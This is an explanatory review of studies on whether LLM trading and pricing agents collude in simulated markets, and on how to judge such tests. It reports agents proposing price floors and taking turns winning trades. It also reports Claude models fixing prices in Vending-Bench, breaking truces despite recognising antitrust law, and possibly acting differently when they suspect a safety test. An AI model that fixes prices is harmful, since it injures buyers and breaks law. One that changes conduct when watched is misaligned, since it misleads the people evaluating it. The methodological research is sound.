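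### Scoring conversations for illegality

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the auction mentioned earlier in which traders can stay silent by sending an empty message. Three buyers and three sellers trade for eight rounds. The prompt tells each agent that it is an "execution algorithm", that it should maximise its cumulative profit, and that another system handles its risk checks. Buyers and sellers can all message each other, privately if they choose. The prompt does not suggest that they coordinate.

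OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored them for illegality out of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3 itself, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o.

The quoted messages leave little doubt that some sellers tried to fix prices. They proposed minimum asks, told each other not to undercut and took turns winning the best trades. The percentages are harder to interpret. The post doesn't compare prices with and without chat, so we can't tell whether the agreements had much effect on what buyers paid.

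The scores also cover conduct that isn't a sellers' cartel. In a version where sellers couldn't message each other, a DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer what to bid so they could trade at 32 and undercut the others. That game scored 10. Arranging bids in advance may break an exchange's rules, but a seller who wins a customer with a lower price is competing with the other sellers.

Agrawal and colleagues checked their judge by having it score 500 rounds ten times each, and the scores hardly changed. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could make the same mistakes every time. Comparing its scores with those of antitrust lawyers or economists would be a better test of accuracy.

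### The missing human control

Neither study includes human traders, so a high collusion rate can't show that the behavior is peculiar to AI. People with a private channel conspire too, and an AI judge would probably have scored many of the conversations in Fonseca and Normann's experiment as highly illegal.

The published results from the LessWrong auction don't show whether the models collude more than people would. If human sellers scored 7 or more in 80% of games, Grok 4's rate of 75% would look ordinary and the other models would look restrained. If human sellers reached that score in only 10% of games, all 13 models would look more collusive than people.

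LLM agents may also behave much like humans in double auctions. Human sellers who conspired in Isaac and Plott's double auctions had only a limited effect on prices, and Agrawal and colleagues' LLM sellers talked a lot about coordination without clearly raising trade prices. But the two markets have different rules, so this similarity is only weak evidence.

A human version of Agrawal and colleagues' chat experiment would take 200 people, with ten traders in each of 20 sessions. People don't normally write out a plan every round, so the comparison should use messages, with the same judge scoring those from people and agents. The researchers could also pay some sellers according to their average price instead of their profit. If those sellers also held out for a few expensive trades, the boss's message probably works through the incentive it describes.

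To show that LLM agents break the law more readily than the people they might replace, researchers would need evidence on people who face legal penalties. Students face no such penalties in a laboratory, so they would be the wrong control for such a claim.

Other claims don't need a human control group. For example, researchers can test whether chat changes how GPT-4.1 trades by comparing GPT-4.1 with and without chat.

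### Three inferences from one simulated market

Researchers can use a market of LLM agents to draw conclusions about human markets, deployed AI agents, or markets that contain both, and each kind of conclusion needs different evidence.

Researchers can use the agents to draw conclusions about people only if the agents pass the relevant parts of the four tests: average levels, treatment effects, strategies and variation. For example, a claim that chat raises human prices by a certain amount requires evidence that chat's effect on the agents' prices matches its effect on people's. A testbed without human data can't provide this evidence, however many sessions the researchers run.

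To support conclusions about deployed agents, a simulation has to resemble the deployment, whether or not its agents resemble people. The model, prompt, tools, rivals and stakes should be the same in both, or the researcher should show that the differences don't affect the result.

The prompt can greatly affect prices. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, their average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1 and well below the Nash price of 1.47. We could learn little from a test without this instruction about a firm whose lawyers insist on it. But a firm probably wouldn't keep an agent that earns almost nothing, so the instruction it ended up using might have a weaker effect.

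Tools determine which kinds of collusion are possible. For example, an agent that can only submit a price can't email a rival. The agents on the other side of the market may also matter. Agrawal and colleagues' GPT-4.1 sellers earned $451 when all the buyers ran on GPT-4.1 and $603 when some ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the intervals overlap slightly.

Stakes are the hardest part of a market to simulate. In Vending-Bench, a simulation from the AI testing company Andon Labs, models manage vending machines. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water at three dollars and indicated that it knew it was in a simulation. A model that thinks it is playing a game may collude more readily than it would with real customers. But if it suspects a safety test, it may collude less, so the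 direction of the bias is unclear.

To draw conclusions about markets that mix people and AI agents, researchers need to know how each responds to the other. Averaging the prices in an all-human market and an all-AI market can badly mispredict prices in a mixed one. In Werner's experiment, markets with two people and one algorithm had lower prices than markets with either three people or three algorithms. Researchers therefore have to run experiments with human participants, using the mix of people and AI agents they want to study and giving participants realistic information about who is a machine.

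### Whether the agents need to resemble people

If a simulated market is meant to test AI agents, a difference between their behavior and people's is a valid finding. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues that agents are unlike people in many ways and predicts that some institutions will contain only agents. A simulation of such an institution would be less accurate if researchers adjusted the agents to behave like student subjects.

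The objection to this view is that interpreting the results often involves a comparison with human behaviour. This is plain when a researcher calls a collusion rate high without saying compared with what. Theoretical predictions can also depend on human behaviour. Economists expect double auctions to reach the competitive price largely because human traders reach it so reliably, so a higher price looks suspicious.

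*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that expectation holds for LLM agents. It repeated a 1962 experiment by economist Vernon Smith, with 11 buyers, 11 sellers and a competitive price of $2.00. The agents could not send messages. The table shows the average price in the fifth and last round, and how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

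| Traders | Average price, round 5 | Typical distance from $2.00, round 1 | Typical distance from $2.00, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $2.03 | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 24.7% | 28.1% |

A researcher who tested the Gemini sellers only with a chat channel could have taken a price of $2.24 as evidence of collusion. Agrawal and colleagues treat one-cent price cuts in a stalled market as a possible signal between sellers. But one-cent cuts made up over 90% of improvements to the lowest ask among GPT-5.4 mini sellers, which had no messages to coordinate with. Struski and colleagues conclude that researchers need to know how LLM markets behave without collusion before they can recognise it.

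Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes. Courts developed that requirement for people, whose promises usually give some indication of what they intend to do. An AI agent's messages may be a poorer guide to its conduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in Vending-Bench and then broke 11 truces. The model recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes. A test that judges agents only by their messages would count the agreements but miss the broken truces.

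A testbed for AI agents therefore needs a baseline that makes sense for AI agents, but the agents don't have to resemble people. The most useful baseline is the same market without the suspected cause, such as the chat channel or the boss's message. Researchers should also compare the agents' agreements with the prices they then set. To claim that the agents are worse than people, or that a court would find them guilty, researchers also need evidence from people or legal experts.

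### From two identical sellers to five different ones

Suppose tests show an average collusion index of 0.8 on price in markets with two copies of the same model. A competition authority wants to know what this implies for a market with five sellers, each running on a different model.

The score can change with the number of sellers even if the agents' prices do not. In the logit market that most of the pricing studies use, two sellers who charge about 1.83 score 0.8. Five sellers who charge the same price would score only 0.66, because the Nash price falls to 1.31 and the price that maximizes joint profit rises to 2.10.

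Adding sellers would also increase the incentive to undercut. When two sellers both charge 1.83, either can raise its profit for that round by about 14% by cutting its price. With five sellers at that price, the best cut raises a seller's profit by about 50%. This is a reason to expect less collusion, but language models don't reliably respond to incentives as theory predicts. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, the index rose when a third copy of the model joined and fell when a fourth and fifth joined.

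The mix of models adds further uncertainty. In markets with four sellers, average profit scores ranged from −0.15 to 0.92 depending on the mix. The mix closest to the authority's case had one seller from each of four developers. Its average score was 0.02, but 3 of its 20 runs ended near the joint-profit level and another 7 were partly collusive.

| Conclusion from a score of 0.8 | Justified? |
|---|---|
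| Two copies of this model can sustain prices well above Nash in this set-up | Yes |
| The five-seller market is worth testing | Yes |
| The five-seller market will also score about 0.8 | No, since the number of sellers and the models both affect the score |
| The five-seller market will score below 0.8 | Plausible, but one mixture of two models scored 0.92 with four sellers |
| The sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts | No, this requires a test that forces one seller to cut its price |
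| Human sellers would collude as much | No, this requires human data from the same game |
| Real firms that use this model will collude | No, this requires a test with their prompts, tools and rivals |

The authority should ask for prices as well as profits, because a profit score close to 0 wouldn't guarantee that buyers in the five-seller market are safe. The sellers could still be charging more than the joint-profit price, as four copies of GPT-5-nano did.

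Researchers could test the five-seller market directly, but they would need to do more than compute one average. If firms choose among ten models, there are 252 possible sets of five different ones, so researchers would have to sample them, ideally in line with what firms use. Each set would also need many runs. If results varied as much as in the market with four different models, 20 runs would give an average accurate to within about 0.28, and about 160 runs would narrow that to 0.1.

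### Limits that testbeds share with human laboratories

Simulated markets and experiments with people leave out many of the same features of real markets. Agents usually choose one number per round, so they can't lower quality, sign long contracts or offer secret discounts. High prices don't attract new firms. No customer complains and, in most studies, no regulator investigates. These omissions probably make collusion look more durable than it would be in practice.

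Safety tests could also miss collusion because of other features that simulated markets leave out. Real competitors may meet in hundreds of markets at once, over years instead of 30 rounds, which gives them more ways to reward and punish each other. Agrawal and colleagues' auction is more realistic than most in one respect, since its buyers can refuse a high price. Human sellers collude less when they face real buyers.

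Economists can accept such limits when they want to know how one feature, such as chat, affects behaviour with everything else held constant. The same argument supports testbeds that compare conditions, but it is a weaker defence of a headline rate. For example, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations. That result is compatible with a rate anywhere from 43% to 95% in those simulations, and the rate in a real market could be outside that range.

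### Evidence from real markets

Field evidence on LLM pricing is very limited. Keppo and colleagues write that deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data, although they mention Delta Airlines' announcement that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, finds that few studies observe agents trading with each other in a live market.

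The real deployments that researchers have described are small. Anthropic let Claude run a shop in its office to test how well simulated results carry over to the physical world. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, six models, more than 500 human users and just over $14,000 in sales. These projects test whether an agent can run a business and whether it misbehaves, not whether competing sellers collude. Anthropic's *Project Deal* is closer to a market. Claude agents bargained over employees' real belongings, in some runs with two different Claude models, but the sales were one-off, without repeated competition between the same few firms.

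The best field evidence on algorithmic pricing concerns older software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, who found that profit margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. This suggests that studying one firm's agent alone could miss the effect on prices. A similar study of LLM agents would need data on when each competing firm adopted one, which model it used and what instructions it gave.
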